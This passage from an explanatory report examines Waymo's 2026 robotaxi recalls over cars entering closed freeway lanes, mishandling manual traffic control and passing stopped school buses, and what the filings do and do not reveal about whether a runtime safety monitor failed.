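| November, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November | Cars may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it |
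| November, manual traffic control | 4,488 | A collision after something briefly hid the officer whose directions the car was following | Cars need to respond better to manual commands |

The June notice, as CBS News describes it, gives the most information about detection, because it attributes the incidents to a failure to recognise the closures. But it describes the driving software as a whole, without specifying whether a separate monitor checked the cars' view of the road or their planned path, or whether any alarm went off.

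The accounts of the November filing give even less detail about the cause. They describe what the cars did, which several faults could have caused. A car might have missed the cones, or detected them but misjudged which lane they closed. It might also have planned a path through the closed lane that passed every collision check because the lane was empty. Tsai and Hariri's simulated filters failed in this last way. When they checked only for driving safety, they let the car enter restricted areas. The accounts don't show that the same thing happened to Waymo's cars, so the recalls are not evidence that a runtime monitor failed.

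Waymo's closed-lane incidents are evidence that the complete system, whatever safeguards it had, did not reliably keep the cars out of those lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the incidents of October and November. California nevertheless barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" to people in construction zones. A closed lane is meant to protect workers on foot, even when it looks empty. In another incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

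Waymo is keeping its cars off all US freeways while it works on a permanent fix. This crude measure narrows the ODD instead of improving detection, so it works even if nobody yet knows which part of the system failed and does not depend on a car recognising a closed lane. Waymo had already finished updating its software for the traffic-control problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

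An update of that kind still has to be shown to work on the road. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into an earlier Waymo update that was meant to make the cars wait for stopped school buses. Waymo said most of the violations occurred after that update was in place.
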